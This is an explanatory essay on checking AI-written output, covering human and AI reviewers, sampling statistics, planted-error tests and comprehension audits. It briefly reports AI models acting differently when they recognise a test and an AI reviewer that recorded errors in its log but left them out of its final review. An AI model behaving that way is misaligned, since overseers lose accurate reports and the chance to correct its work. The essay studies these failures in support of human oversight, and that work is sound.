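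Random selection also keeps the statistics valid when software does part of the checking. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines scores from AI judges with human checks of 5–15% of the items. Its error guarantees depend on randomly choosing which items people check, so they held even when the judges were biased or shared most of their errors.

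AI models may themselves behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a reason to draw samples from real work after the fact.

### Harm that comes before the audit

Customers have usually read a message by the time an auditor does. If staff read 300 of a million messages a day, a particular faulty message has a 0.03% chance of being among them. A clean sample that day doesn't help a patient who received the wrong dose, because it is evidence about the system rather than her message, and it is compatible with up to 10,000 other faulty messages. Whether a careful audit fulfills the sender's responsibility to her is a moral question that the statistics don't settle.

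One remedy is to hold the output until the audit is over. A country importing livestock, for example, may ask for tests on a sample of the animals in a shipment before accepting it. A retailer can also hold 10,000 product descriptions for a day, but a customer using a chatbot expects an answer in seconds. Even when output can be held, a batch that passes the audit still goes out with any faulty items outside the sample.

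When an auditor finds a fault, the company can also search for others like it. If one email gives the wrong refund deadline, software can find every other email from that template, and the company can write to the people who received them. This repairs some of the damage for customers whose messages nobody sampled. It works best when many messages share the same fault, since a search that starts from a one-off error finds nothing more.

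### When it helps to read more

Going from 300 to 3,000 readings a day takes a company from a couple of hours of one person's time to three or four full-time readers. If they detect faults as poorly as Anthropic's testers did, the upper bound on the fault rate after a day with no faults found drops from 7.4% to about 0.7%. More reading therefore makes up for a low detection rate, provided that each kind of fault has some chance of being noticed. It also overcomes clustering if the extra outputs come from new groups, and it reveals changes sooner if the company spreads the reading over the month. For rare, severe harm, it works only where the dangerous class of outputs is small enough to read in full.

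The extra 2,700 readings won't catch a fault that the readers can't recognise, and they won't reveal a slant if each reader still judges one message at a time. They also don't help if staff can predict the sample, and more visits may even have helped Chile's fish vendors learn faster. On a day with a million messages, 997,000 people would still receive one that no auditor had read.

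## Using AI systems to read AI output

A program can read all of a company's million daily messages, which no affordable team of people can. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review already covers more code changes than human review. How much the people responsible for the text still know about it depends on what they use the program to do.

Suppose the manager with the 40-page market report hands it to an AI reviewer instead of reading it. The reviewer could act as a gate that accepts or rejects the report. If it accepts, she knows first-hand only that a program passed the report. She can't explain the contents or say whether the program checked the units on page 31 against those in the other tables.

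The model could instead pick out five of the 40 pages for her to read. She can judge those herself, but all she knows about the other 35 is that the model ranked them lower.

Or the AI system could write her a one-page summary. This option may leave her feeling best informed, because she can talk about the sales figures and the recommendation. But she has read only the summary, and she can't tell from it what was left out.

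### Accepting or rejecting code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers as gates for accepting or rejecting 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but after stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels, 55 were labelled wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort.

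The AI reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and setting. The best reviewer was Opus, the largest model, at high effort. It caught 30 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, at about 12 cents a review. Roughly one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, accepting only the patches this reviewer approved would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%.

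The researchers chose these faults because ordinary tests had missed them, so they were unusually hard. The labels may also be too strict, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. Some of the "misses" could therefore be reasonable acceptances. The conclusion that no setting was strong is more credible because Shen works for a company that makes this kind of gate.

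### Choosing what a person should read

Results are better when the model only has to point a person to likely faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes from 98 public projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged and missed the other half, which were fixed later. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, did so 47.7% of the time.

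AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two private code collections at a large company than on public benchmarks. Fewer of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines alone, and the models can't have seen that code in training. A company that buys an AI reviewer based on its public scores should therefore expect it to do worse on the company's own code.

In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best AI code reviewers found only about a third of 174 known defects. Most of the misses were probably due to the set-up, because the reviewers ran on older or smaller models and had no tools for exploring or running the code. Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. Useful comments are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer catches serious faults.

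AI reviews can also draw a person's attention toward minor problems. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor issues but did not find more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### False alarms

Estimates of how many of AI reviewers' comments are wrong vary widely. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are right. Some versions of Claude Code found 23–29% of the known issues with a precision of 7–8%, or about twelve unconfirmed comments for each confirmed one. The paper's own tool had a precision of 25–38% but found 12–20% of the issues. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), four review methods had a precision below 10%.

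But these studies count a comment as right only if it matches a list of known issues. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), people read 92 comments from four AI tools and judged 84% of them useful. Yet the tools addressed only 20–32% of the issues that the original human reviewers had raised. So the tools often raise valid points that are missing from the list, and precision figures based on such lists are too low.

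Some confident reports are wrong, though. In May 2026, a report by Anthropic's Mythos model labeled five vulnerabilities as confirmed in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers accepted only one after review, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026).

### Finding errors in prose

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the paper. The best of twelve AI reviewers found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine learning papers. Two small models trained on human reviews found under 3%.

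The choice of model mattered most. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%, given the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. Saying that an AI system checked a text is therefore of little use without naming the system. The false-positive rate on clean copies was below 10% for most reviewers, but AI models and software made these judgements too, and the researchers compared them with a person's on only one paper.

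Errors of reasoning seem harder for AI systems to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) used smaller models and altered one finding, result or conclusion in each of 115 papers. The best reviewer reported 27% of the alterations. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them.

| Test | Faults found | False alarms |
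|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, wrong patches | 22–55% | 6–20% of correct patches |
| Yang and colleagues, known bugs, best agent | 72% | not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues, known defects | 7–34% | depends on the AI judge |
| Zhang and colleagues, issues people had raised | 20–32% | 16% of 92 comments not useful |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, errors in papers | under 3% to 81% | below 10% for most systems |
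| Litvak, errors in papers | 30–71% | not measured |

### When reviewers miss the same faults

If one reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always err together, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share m:

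share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%.

Different models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If the overlap keeps growing with accuracy, better models will be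 less independent when they review each other's output.

The review studies also suggest that AI tools miss many of the same issues, much as their errors overlap on forecasts and exam questions. If the four tools that Zhang and colleagues tested had missed issues independently, together they would have addressed about 69% of the issues. They actually addressed 41.5%, not far above the 32.1% that the best tool addressed alone.

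Pooling worked better for Litvak, whose systems together caught 93 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. But the eleven systems in his main comparison wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but someone still has to sort them. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

Running the same model again is no substitute for a different reviewer. Litvak's repeat runs found no additional errors, and when Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews with Opus, none of the verdicts changed.

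A human reviewer may complement a model better than a second model would. In the data from Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. That works out to a correlation of only about 0.17 between the humans' misses and the model's, and together they caught 82.1% of the bugs. The true correlation is probably higher, because the collection excludes bugs that nobody has found.

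AI judges may also favour text like their own. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this "self-enhancement" bias. Yang and colleagues guarded against it by taking the majority verdict of AI judges from three companies.

The data from Pereira and colleagues allow a rough check of whether AI judges favour models from their own family, because several judges rated the same comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated far more of them useful than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The gap was 17 points for single-pass comments by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 23 points for those by Google's Gemma, so GPT-5.4 appears to give high ratings whichever model wrote the comments. This evidence is weak because GPT-5.4 rated 99% of GPT-5.2's comments useful, which left almost no room for a higher rating. The judges' general disagreement is more worrying. One judge rated 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while another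 rated only 36.6% useful.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can distort the source or omit something from it. METR's investigators encountered both problems when AI agents wrote up the attack on Hugging Face for them. The studies of automated reviewers suggest that a second model would often fail to detect such errors.

A reviewer has to compare a statement with its source to catch a distortion. Some of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted misstate what a cited paper found, sometimes by reversing its conclusion. In astrophysics, even the system that retrieved and read the cited papers caught only 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, the best systems caught up to 60%.

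Omissions are probably harder for AI systems to catch. Seven of the 100 errors Litvak introduced escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged it. He also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models struggled to identify what was missing from a document even when given the original. Checking a summary for omissions is much the same task.

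An AI reviewer can also find an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* describes errors that the AI reviewer recorded in its working log but left out of the final review. A person who read only the review would conclude that the program had missed them.

People can check for distortions by tracing a few of the summary's sentences back to the source. That won't reveal an omission, because no sentence in the summary leads to it. To find omissions, the manager has to read some pages of the report chosen at random and check whether the summary includes what matters on them. If she reads ten of the 40 pages, she has a one in four chance of reading page 31.

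### Correcting a model's count with a small human sample

A company that wants to know its overall fault rate can use even an imperfect AI judge, provided that people measure the judge's error. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced it in *Science* in 2023, in an article cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) comes down to this:

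corrected rate = judge's rate on everything − (judge's rate − people's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge reads a million messages and flags 44,000, or 4.4%. People then read 1,000 messages chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| In the sample of 1,000 | People: faulty | People: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Judge passed it | 14 | 946 | 960 |
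| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the sample, the judge flagged 4.0% of the messages and people found 5.0% faulty, so the judge's rate is one percentage point too low. The corrected rate is 4.4% − (4.0% − 5.0%) = 5.4%, or about 54,000 faulty messages instead of 44,000.

The human sample alone would have given 5.0%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.35 points. The corrected estimate has a smaller margin, about 0.83 points, because almost all of its uncertainty comes from the 18 messages on which people and the judge disagreed, rather than from all 50 faults, as in the human sample. Without the judge, people would have to read about 2,650 messages to get the same precision.

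*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead starts from the judge's detection rate (36 of 50, or 72%) and its false-alarm rate (4 of 950, or 0.42%). The corrected rate is (4.4 − 0.42) ÷ (72 − 0.42), or about 5.6%, well within the margin.

The gain disappears if the judge is poor. As a rough rule, the basic method helps only when people and the judge disagree on fewer messages than are faulty. At a fault rate of 5%, 1,000 messages would include 50 faulty ones, but a judge as accurate as Opus at high effort in the Django test would disagree with people on about 77. The company would then do better to rely on the human sample alone, or to use a refined version that gives a weak judge less weight.

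The correction also depends on the human readers being right. If they notice only half of the faults, the corrected total will be about half the true one. If they can see the judge's verdicts while they read, automation bias may lead them to agree with its mistakes, which would make a bad judge look accurate. Even when the correction works, it produces only a total, so the company can learn that the judge let through many faulty messages but not which ones.

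### Whether automated review can replace human readers

The case for automated review is strongest for repetitive checks, because boredom doesn't affect a model after fifty harmless prompts. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands, while people approved most of them. In the data from Yang and colleagues, agents did better than people on severe bugs and reliability problems, but people did better on code that would be hard to maintain. Some practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed conclude that human review may no longer be necessary.

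Models can also approve work reflexively. At low effort, Opus accepted 70 of the 90 Django patches, 18 of them without any reasoning beforehand. Yang and colleagues also found agents that relied on a misleading description of a change instead of checking the code. A company can fix some of this by paying for more effort, which doesn't work nearly as well with a tired employee.

The argument against handing review to AI systems is that review does more than find faults. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it also spreads knowledge through a team and trains newcomers, and some practitioners fear that developers who hand over review will stop understanding their own systems. A better detection rate doesn't answer this objection, because even if an AI system caught every fault, the manager would still be unable to explain her report to the board.

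The dispute is easier to settle for fault-finding alone, because a company can test an AI reviewer on the company's own output. Pereira and colleagues recommend trying review agents on known defects before using them, and advise against letting them decide what gets merged. The test has to use faults that people have confirmed, since another model may make the same mistakes as the reviewer. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models, some that found more bugs overall missed up to 8.9% that the other model had caught, so a company that upgrades its reviewer has to test it again.

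## Testing whether reviewers read and understood

A company can test its human reviewers much as it tests its AI reviewers, by planting known faults in the material they review and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this once with dangerous commands. Doing it routinely would show a company what share of faults its own reviewers catch, which it needs to know to interpret a sample in which they found none.

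*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, notes that people often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without saying what the human verifies or how the human's accuracy is tracked. It treats human oversight as one more check whose reliability has to be established.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for over twenty years. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce software that showed screeners fictional guns at random and recorded their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The method, threat image projection, merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon with the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries now require it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few planted weapons have to retrain and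 pass a test before returning to work.

Testers who plant items repeatedly can measure how the same person's performance changes over time, which Anthropic could not do with a single planted command. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes, and their performance fell faster as the shift went on.

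Judging individual reviewers takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results over time, using a large and representative set of planted items, and allowing for their difficulty. Suppose a company retrains every reviewer who catches less than half of the planted errors. A reviewer whose true rate is 60% would fail by bad luck about 13% of the time with 20 planted errors, but only about 2% with 100.

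### Estimating the errors that remain

Suppose an editor plants 100 errors in a set of AI-written reports. Reviewers catch 60 of them and also find 30 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewers have found 60% of those too. The reports therefore contained 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real errors, and 20 remain. In general:

real errors remaining = real errors caught × (planted errors missed ÷ planted errors caught)

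Even if the condition holds, 20 is a rough estimate. With numbers this small, the 95% range runs from about 6 to 34.

If the condition fails, the estimate can be much further off. If reviewers caught only 30% of the real errors, the reports contained 100 and 70 remain. If they caught 90%, only about 3 remain. In both cases they would have caught 60 of the 100 planted errors, so the catch rate for planted errors alone can't show that the estimate is wrong.

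Airport baggage screening seems to use many unrealistic test images, which is worrying. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 planted images from a European airport. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, 34% looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of the images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag.

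Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images of weapons, but the researchers conclude that this probably overstates how many real weapons they would catch. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so they missed at most 18% of those, compared with 12% of all planted images. Comparisons between screeners are more trustworthy, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test.

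Sorting errors by type can improve the estimate for text. Suppose that half of the 100 planted errors were typos and half were wrong figures, and that reviewers caught 45 typos and 15 wrong figures. The 30 real errors they found were 18 typos and 12 wrong figures. At those rates, the reports contained about 20 real typos and 40 wrong figures. That leaves about 30 real errors unfound, 28 of them wrong figures, compared with the 20 estimated without sorting.

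A company can also test the condition directly by planting real faults that customers or later checks found in the past, then comparing how often reviewers catch these with how often they catch invented ones. The real faults will probably still be a little too easy to catch, because they can't include any that nobody ever noticed.

### Squirrels in police reports

Axon sells police body cameras and Draft One, software that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into a draft so that officers read it carefully. In one example, an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". Officers can't copy the text or submit the report until they remove the errors.

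Planting an absurd sentence is a weak test of reading. An officer can find a sentence about a squirrel by skimming and still miss that the draft attributes a threat to the wrong brother. She can also try to submit the report unread and look for the absurd sentence only after the software stops her. By the formula above, an officer who removes every planted error has left no real ones. That estimate is wrong because real errors are much harder to see than the planted ones.

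The setting also doesn't seem to measure how well officers catch the planted errors. The audit entries listed in the guide cover requests for drafts and signed statements that the officer has reviewed the report, but not how many errors she missed on her first attempt. The software must detect those errors to block the report, so a catch rate should be easy to record.

Another option requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Deleting planted errors doesn't count towards the total, but moving words around does. An officer can therefore meet the requirement by reordering sentences. Officers with accurate drafts also have to rewrite lines that were fine.

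In the interview *Reporting Live*, a developer of Draft One describes the planted errors as one of several safeguards, which also include blanks that officers have to fill in. Even this mild test seems unpopular with police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that feedback on it was generally "not-great".

The digital-rights group EFF objected in July 2025 that nobody could tell which parts of a report the AI had written, so nobody could tell how often officers corrected its mistakes. Axon's guide now describes an option, off by default, to keep the original draft. A department that turns it on could see what an officer changed, but not whether she read the rest. The saved draft doesn't include the planted errors.

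A more informative version would plant plausible errors, such as a wrong street or a swapped name, and record whether the officer noticed them before the software revealed them. It would also be riskier, because a missed false address could end up as evidence in court, while a missed squirrel only embarrasses the officer. Anthropic avoided this danger because approving its planted command did nothing. A test that plants errors in live text needs an equally reliable way to remove them.

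### How much a reviewer has to understand

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice faults, not whether they understand the text. A manager who corrects a planted error in the units of a market report may still be unable to explain how the evidence supports its recommendation.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight requires a minimum understanding of the task, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person must understand enough to check the AI's work, step in when something goes wrong and take responsibility for decisions. For example, a developer doesn't need to remember a programming language's syntax but must be able to reason about how the program can fail.

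They distinguish a lack of understanding from automation bias. If an AI system has done the reasoning for years, even a sceptical reviewer who checks every output may lose the ability to work out what went wrong.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly below the threshold, because the AI system compensates for the missing understanding on ordinary days until an unusual problem exposes it. This is plausible, but a sudden failure could also follow a slow loss of understanding with no sharp threshold.

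A single threshold wouldn't suit everyone. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that adequate understanding depends on the person, the thing to be understood and the purpose. A board member needs to know why page 3 of the market report recommends leasing a warehouse, while the analyst who maintains the forecast needs to know how it handles missing data. Lin and colleagues partly allow for this by tying the threshold to a field or role.

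According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin's team proposes periodic checks without AI help but doesn't specify an audit that could stop an AI developer from releasing a system. Bodkin's team proposes one, called the comprehension audit.

### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit resembles an oral thesis defence. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to account for all of it, even if it involved hundreds of agent runs.

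The auditors can do only a limited number of audits, some of which are picked at random. They first study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They may use AI to learn the material, but they must understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves. They can skip the meeting if the records already show that people understood the work or if the risk is low, but audits picked at random always include a meeting.

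The team learns of the audit when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must happen before anyone who didn't understand the work has time to catch up. If the team misses the deadline, the work goes on hold until they meet. In the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, the researchers may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time.

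Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect. The required depth varies:

| Depth | Subject | What the researchers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | A thorough explanation, including how the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results and how the team reached them |
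| Limited | Inner workings of models, root causes of their behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

The paper illustrates the grading with two fictional cases, which Anthropic's Claude Fable generated and the researchers edited. In one, a team lead says that when his program ranks the results, it leaves out test runs that stopped early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

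In the other case, an engineer can't explain an odd result, but he has already noticed it, recorded it as unresolved and considered what it might affect. His team passes, even though he can't justify leaving the odd run out of the report. A pass therefore shows that people know their work, including its gaps, but it is weak evidence that the work is correct.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. Auditors can give a conditional pass for gaps in less critical areas, or for gaps that a departing colleague left behind, and they set a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough to fail. The team must then stop developing that piece of work, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap, and an appeal doesn't lift it automatically. A unit that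 fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

### What 17 audits can show

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The detection formula used earlier for samples of text gives the same result, since the chance that all 17 contributions would pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%.

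This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the chance of exposing at least one drops to 90%. The chance also falls when failures are rarer: at a failure rate of 5%, even perfect auditors have only a 58% chance. Seventeen passes in a quarter don't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of about one contribution in six.

Failing a team that understands its work is also a serious mistake, because one failure can stop a release. If auditors wrongly fail 3% of such teams, a company where every team understands its work would still have at least one false failure in about 40% of quarters.

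### Objections to comprehension audits

Researchers could cram between the audit notice and the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and a search for records from the time of the work. A quick learner may still pass, since it is hard to prove when she learned something. But if the prospect of an audit makes researchers cram before they approve their work, they are doing the reading that the audit is meant to encourage.

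Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. The proposed remedy is mandatory outside audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor, plus a board that oversees the auditors. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that existing verification organisations mostly depend on AI companies cooperating voluntarily, which puts their independence in doubt. The objection therefore largely stands unless the law requires such audits.

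After a failed audit, a researcher could take the blame even though her employer gave her no time to read. Under the proposal, the team shares the duty to understand, an executive is responsible for fixing a failure, and the company may not discipline anyone or lower their performance ratings for it. These rules protect her from formal penalties, but her colleagues will still know that her answer delayed the release.

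Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, plus about 150 hours of the company's time. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. The pilot wouldn't halt any releases, so the estimate also omits the cost of a delayed release, which could easily be the largest cost.

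That cost gives competing companies a reason to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that company leaders also have reason to fear losing track of their own research, and that the strongest protection would be rules that bind all competitors. They are encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

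Bodkin and colleagues report no real-world trial of comprehension audits and call their grading criteria immature. In the pilot they propose, auditors would grade each meeting separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would suggest that the criteria are clear, but not that they measure understanding. The researchers acknowledge that finding no gaps in a pilot could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect gaps.

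The company could help to tell these apart by planting a few impostors, people who had no part in the work and had prepared from an AI-written summary. Auditors normally check attendees against the project's history, so the review board would have to do that check instead. The share of impostors who failed the audit would be its detection rate.

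## Can a person be responsible for text nobody read?

A failed comprehension audit shows that nobody on a team can explain part of the team's work. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for what a machine did if nobody could have known what it would do.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias gave the argument its best-known form in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which examines who is to blame when a learning machine causes harm. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had kept changing its own settings while in use. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust and that nobody else had enough control to take the blame.

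Applied to unread output, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. Nobody knew the content of an unread output.
3. So nobody is responsible for it.

The argument against blaming the signer is strongest when there is too much text to read. Reading ten streams of output would take 375 full-time readers. Matthias expects that people will be unable to supervise machines in more and more situations, sometimes only because supervision would cost too much, and he doesn't think society will give up those machines. If nobody can read the text and nobody will stop producing it, blaming the signer for its contents looks arbitrary.

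But someone can check a finished report for mistakes before sending it, whereas nobody can inspect a lift's mistake before it happens. Matthias considers having an expert verify every result from a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but he dismisses the idea because the machine is meant for places with no expert, and a clinic that had one wouldn't need the machine. This argument is persuasive for a remote clinic but much less so for text. A 40-page report might take an analyst two weeks to write, but it takes fifty minutes to read, so the AI system is worth having even if somebody reads every word.

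### Choosing not to know

A driver who reverses a van into a cyclist without looking doesn't know the cyclist is there. Few people would accept her ignorance as an excuse, because she chose not to look. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. The driver lacked knowledge at the moment of the accident, but she knew what she was doing and had control over it when she decided to reverse without checking.

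Suppose a manager signs 500 AI-written reports a month, each two pages long, and ten of them contain a serious error. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take about 21 hours. She has the time but spends it on other things. She doesn't know that report 212 understates a customer's debt, but she knows that she is signing reports she hasn't read and that such reports are sometimes wrong. The first premise therefore needs to say that people are also responsible for what they could and should have found out.

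How much blame she deserves is harder to settle. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating blame as a combination of causing harm and being at fault. It notes that legal systems classify faults as intentional, reckless or negligent. Roughly, a reckless person knows about a risk and ignores it, while a negligent person should have noticed it. A manager who has seen the 2% figure and carries on as before is reckless, and one who never asked is negligent. This gives her an incentive not to measure the fault rate, although she can avoid both charges by measuring it and acting on the result.

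The case against her is weaker on causation. If she caught errors at the rate of the physicians in Biro's experiment, reading everything would have stopped about three of the ten faulty reports. She is at fault for all 500 signatures, but her not reading made a difference to only about three of the harms, and often nobody can tell which three. The customer in report 212 therefore can't prove that reading would have helped him. The best reply is that the manager created this uncertainty by not reading, so she shouldn't benefit from it.

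A defender of the gap can also say that the manager is at fault for deciding not to read the report, but not for what it says. If another manager signs 500 reports unread and by luck none is wrong, both have made the same choice, so it seems odd to blame only one of them for a customer's loss. But the same puzzle arises when two drivers are careless and only one hits somebody. It is a real puzzle about luck and blame, and it gives no special reason to excuse people who approve AI text.

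### Answering for a post

Some responsibilities don't depend on knowing the details. A newspaper editor answers for articles she didn't read before publication, and a government minister answers to parliament for letters that officials sent in her name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. It also describes accounts of responsibility that start from the duties of a role or relationship instead of from blame and punishment. Cooper and colleagues observe that people who didn't directly cause a harm may be accountable for it because of their position, money or ability to explain what happened.

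On this view, the manager owes the customer an explanation and a correction because she holds the post, whether or not she was at fault. The first premise may hold for blame, but not for answerability.

The strongest reply is that a minister can ask her officials why they wrote a letter, and they can usually tell her. A manager responsible for an AI-generated report has no such person to ask. She can ask the model, but its answer may be a plausible story with little connection to how it produced the text. Her job therefore requires her to explain the report when nobody can give her the explanation. After a complaint, she can still check the report against its sources and say whether it is right, but she can't say why anyone thought so when it went out, because nobody had considered the question.

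### Knowing the fault rate

The second premise is true of each unread report but misleading about all 500 together. If 2% of reports are faulty and the faults occur independently, the chance that none of the 500 is faulty is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. The manager can be 98% confident in any particular report and still be almost certain that at least one of the reports she signs is faulty, so she can't honestly tell the customers that she had no idea there would be faults.

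Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right about the single item, because the rate gives the manager no reason to hold back report 212 rather than report 213, and the customer wants to know about his own report.

The rate does help with other decisions, such as whether to use the system at all, how many reports to read and whether to warn the recipients. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That responsibility doesn't depend on predicting a particular breakdown. A company that expects ten faulty reports a month and doesn't tell its customers might be responsible in much the same way.

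These replies leave a much smaller gap than the original argument claims. Nobody can explain the contents of a report that was sent out unread, which is a real loss to the person it concerns, but someone may still be to blame or have to pay. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, which makes the gap look wider. In another of his examples, a remote-controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the cost, and he mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread it. If insurance can pay for a loss that is nobody's fault, it can also pay for one caused by an unread report.

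### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The easiest way to close the gap is to hold whoever signs a text responsible for everything in it, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains the danger of this. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if she had little control over what went wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

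One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps sending cooling water to the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full during the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that clogged and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that public blame concentrated on them.

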